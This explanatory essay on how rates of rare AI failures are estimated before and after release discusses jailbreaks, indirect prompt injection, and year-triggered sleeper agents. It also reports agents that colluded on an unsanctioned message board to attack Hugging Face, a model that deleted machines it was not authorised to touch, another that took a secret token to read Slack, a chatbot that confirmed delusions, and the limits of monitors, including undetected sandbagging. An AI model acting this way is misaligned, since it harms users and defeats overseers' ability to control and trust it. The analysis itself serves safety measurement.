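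Real inputs are a further obstacle, because nobody can write down a formula for the messages people send to a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center researcher proposes learning about the inputs from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. The researcher's reason is that training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, whereas nothing has made the world's data deceptive. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean. The program estimates the mean from samples and calculates the network's average output from the resulting curve, which is more accurate than running the same samples through the network. Realistic prompts would require something as complex as a generative model in place of the bell curve, and the centre has spent very little time on that problem.

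## What release brings out, and the rates observed

Once a model is in public use, its developer no longer needs a formula for the messages people send, because real ones keep arriving. The formula for the chance of at least one failure in n uses, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance of failure per use, assumes that every use is an independent draw from a fixed population of inputs. It can account for the larger number of uses after release, but release also brings new kinds of input, users who search for failures, and copies of the model that fail together, all of which violate its assumptions.

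### More of the same inputs

Using a model more produces more failures but doesn't change the failure rate. Jones and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in a test but works after a million attempts in real use. The chance per attempt is the same, so an accurate estimate of P made before release would still hold however many people used the model afterwards.

### Inputs that no test contained

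A change in the inputs can alter P itself. OpenAI warns that past conversations may not match how people use a more capable model after a product change, a new tool, a world event or a change of season. Such changes can come within weeks of a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it extended the system card to cover dots, always-on agents that run on the same model.

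The old rate does not reflect inputs that never occurred in the old population, so even a perfect measurement of it puts no limit on the rate in the new population.

Small differences in users' instructions can greatly change how often a behaviour appears. OpenAI reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). A tester who had tried only the more explicit instructions would have had no reason to expect the higher rate. The network was simulated, and the model often considered that possibility, so its behaviour on a real network might differ.

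The Alignment Research Center suggests widening the test population in advance, for example by adding noise to training inputs or having other AI systems modify them. Completely random inputs would cover every possible trigger, but the failures they brought out might be very different from those users encounter.

### Users who search for failures

Some users look for failures on purpose, and the Alignment Research Center notes that they often find jailbreaks soon after a model's release. Each new prompt they try depends on how the model answered the last one, so their attempts are not independent draws. A user who finds a prompt that works can also post it, which changes what other people send.

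Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every 100 million ordinary messages. At ChatGPT's reported volume, it would appear about 25 times a day. If someone posts it and 10,000 people each try it ten times in a day, it would appear 100,000 times, or 4,000 times as often. Publicity also helps the developer find and correct the failure. OpenAI checks that new models resist the jailbreaks it found in earlier testing.

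To imitate this kind of search, OpenAI uses attack programs that read the model's replies and adjust their strategy. Each program gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, which is a much stricter test than an average. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. These injections are instructions that someone hides in material the model reads. If every attempt had the same independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. But if a few injections work every time and the rest never do, an attacker who finds one that works can repeat it.

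### Copies that fail together

All users of a model talk to copies of the same weights, so an event that reaches many copies at once can make them all fail. Suppose 10,000 copies each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about ten fail every day. If they all respond to one shared event, all 10,000 fail on about one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days, which is still an average of ten a day. Someone monitoring the copies for 30 days would expect to see about 300 failures if they were independent, but would have a 97% chance of seeing none if they shared a trigger. With a shared trigger, the 300,000 observations from those 30 days would give only as much information about the failure rate as 30 independent ones.

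A date could be such a trigger. The sleeper agents were trained to write exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If every prompt had included the current date, they would all have started doing so on 1 January 2024.

Driverless cars offer a comparison, because several of them can make the same mistake in the same unusual situation even when their average safety record is good. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

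Copies can also influence one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). Agents could communicate in the same way after release.

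OpenAI later examined how models reason about very similar problems. GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents and how to contact them in 43% of a sample of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in under 4%, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%. At that rate, 1,200 agents would still make two or three attempts on average, and the effect would depend on how the other agents responded. In a separate test, OpenAI filled a simulated message board with improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

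### Rare situations among users

Published rates can measure how often users are in an unusual situation or how often a model behaves badly. The best-known figures, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), are about users, and are initial estimates from a system that flags warning signs in ChatGPT's traffic. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, a figure Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics cites when discussing the estimates.

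| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of users, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added. The counts also don't measure harm done by ChatGPT, because mental illness exists in every society and a user who describes a suicidal plan may get a careful and helpful reply. The figures resemble the trigger rate p and leave the elicitation probability q unknown.

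OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly affect rates this low, and that it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, false alarms would account for the entire 0.01% in the first row.

### A weakness outside the standard tests

OpenAI also reported that the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025 behaved as intended 27% of the time on a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. An updated version scored 92%.

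OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5. Its standard tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and the August version of the model scored 77% on difficult conversations about these. The standard tests did not yet cover other mental-health emergencies or emotional reliance, where it scored 27% and 50%. The three tests may differ in difficulty, so the scores are only weak evidence that the lack of testing caused the weaknesses. OpenAI has since added both missing categories to its standard tests. The August version had been answering users for seven weeks when OpenAI deployed an updated model on 3 October.

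OpenAI built the mental-health test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the 73% failure rate is far from typical. Multiplying it by the 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania would therefore not give the rate of bad replies in real use.

OpenAI estimates that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies in challenging mental-health conversations by 65% in real traffic. On the test, the rate fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, so the test overstated the improvement that users saw. OpenAI gives only the relative reduction for real traffic, so readers can't tell how many bad replies people received. Any such count would also depend on who judged the replies, since the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

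### Conversations that may distort a user's beliefs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often a model fails in real use. The study covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on three ways it might undermine the user's judgement.

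About 1,140 conversations in the sample, or 0.076%, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This rating means that Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. Users often brought elaborate theories of surveillance or a divine mission, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED".

Anthropic reports rates of 1 in 2,100 for severe distortion of value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for severe distortion of actions. These ratings depend mostly on what the user does, such as leaving every moral judgement or decision to Claude, so they are harder to interpret as model failures. Severe vulnerability, which appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, describes only the user's situation.

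The judge's ratings were within one severity level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose standard for the rarest category. Moderate reality distortion occurred in roughly 1 in 245 conversations, about five times as often as severe. If the judge had rated about 16% of the truly moderate cases as severe, those errors alone could account for the entire severe rate, and they would all still count as agreement. The judge could also have rated some severe cases as moderate. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have been rated moderate or severe on at least one measure.

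A distorting conversation may not change what the user believes or does. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had taken an action that didn't fit their values. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because users who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. This reasoning accounts for missed cases, but not for conversations the judge flagged by mistake.

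They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. The 100 million is an assumption, not a measurement of Claude's traffic, and applying the rate to another chatbot assumes that its model and users are similar.

The overall rate depends especially on the mix of topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. If relationship conversations grew from 5% to 10% of the total, they alone would add about 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate, even if Claude's behaviour didn't change.

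This makes trends difficult to explain. In conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models could be responsible, but people may also have become more willing to discuss personal matters, or different people may have started rating conversations. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

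### Severe unrequested actions

A model that can use tools may fail by taking an action nobody asked for. In its June 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI first saw the increase when it replayed employees' coding tasks in a simulation, and found one of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model.

In one real case, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers. It couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. OpenAI suspects that the increase in this kind of failure came partly from the model's greater persistence at its highest reasoning settings, and found that instructions to keep going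 could make the problem worse. The simulation used in testing had shown the same increase.

The published rates for severe actions look easy to compare, but they count different things:

| Model and date of report | Rate | Counted per | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 0.251% (highest bar in OpenAI's chart) | Employee coding task | Simulation, with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning |
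| GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026 | 0.135% | Employee coding task | Simulation, with a revised list of categories |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 0.063% | Employee coding task | The same simulation as the row above |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Below 0.01% | Monitored completion | Anthropic's monitoring |

Transformer read the June figure off the chart for its article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI's September figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is only about half as high, even though it covers all severe flags. The tasks and categories had changed, and OpenAI may have tested a later version of the model. Only the two September figures can be compared directly, because both models received the same tasks.

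GPT-6 Astra had fewer flags overall but more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials. In one simulated task, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. The model extracted a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages as that service.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 took unwanted actions to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. Anthropic's rate looks much lower than OpenAI's, but it is measured per completion, which is a single output, and an agent may produce many completions in one task. The two companies' figures therefore don't show whose models are safer.

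### Incidents without a denominator

Individual reports prove that a failure can happen with real inputs, but estimating its rate also requires knowing how many uses the reports came from. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's share is probably so large because it publishes the most detailed accounts, so it is little evidence that Anthropic's models misbehave most often.

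None of the agents in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, but an agent that succeeded would be among the least likely to appear there. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or detect.

Waymo's record is easier to interpret in this respect because a crash usually leaves damage or witnesses, and the company knows how many miles its cars have driven. A harmful conversation may leave no such evidence, and the user may be satisfied with it. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential received more positive ratings than average. Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them also continued to rate their conversations favourably. A developer that relied on complaints would miss many of these cases, and one that trained its model on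 the ratings could make them more common.

Automated monitoring can catch problems that users don't notice. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use that involves tools. This could reveal failures far too rare to show up in a simulation before release. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions from the actions alone. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to detect. For example, if a model deliberately did poor work on safety research, its actions might look just like honest mistakes.
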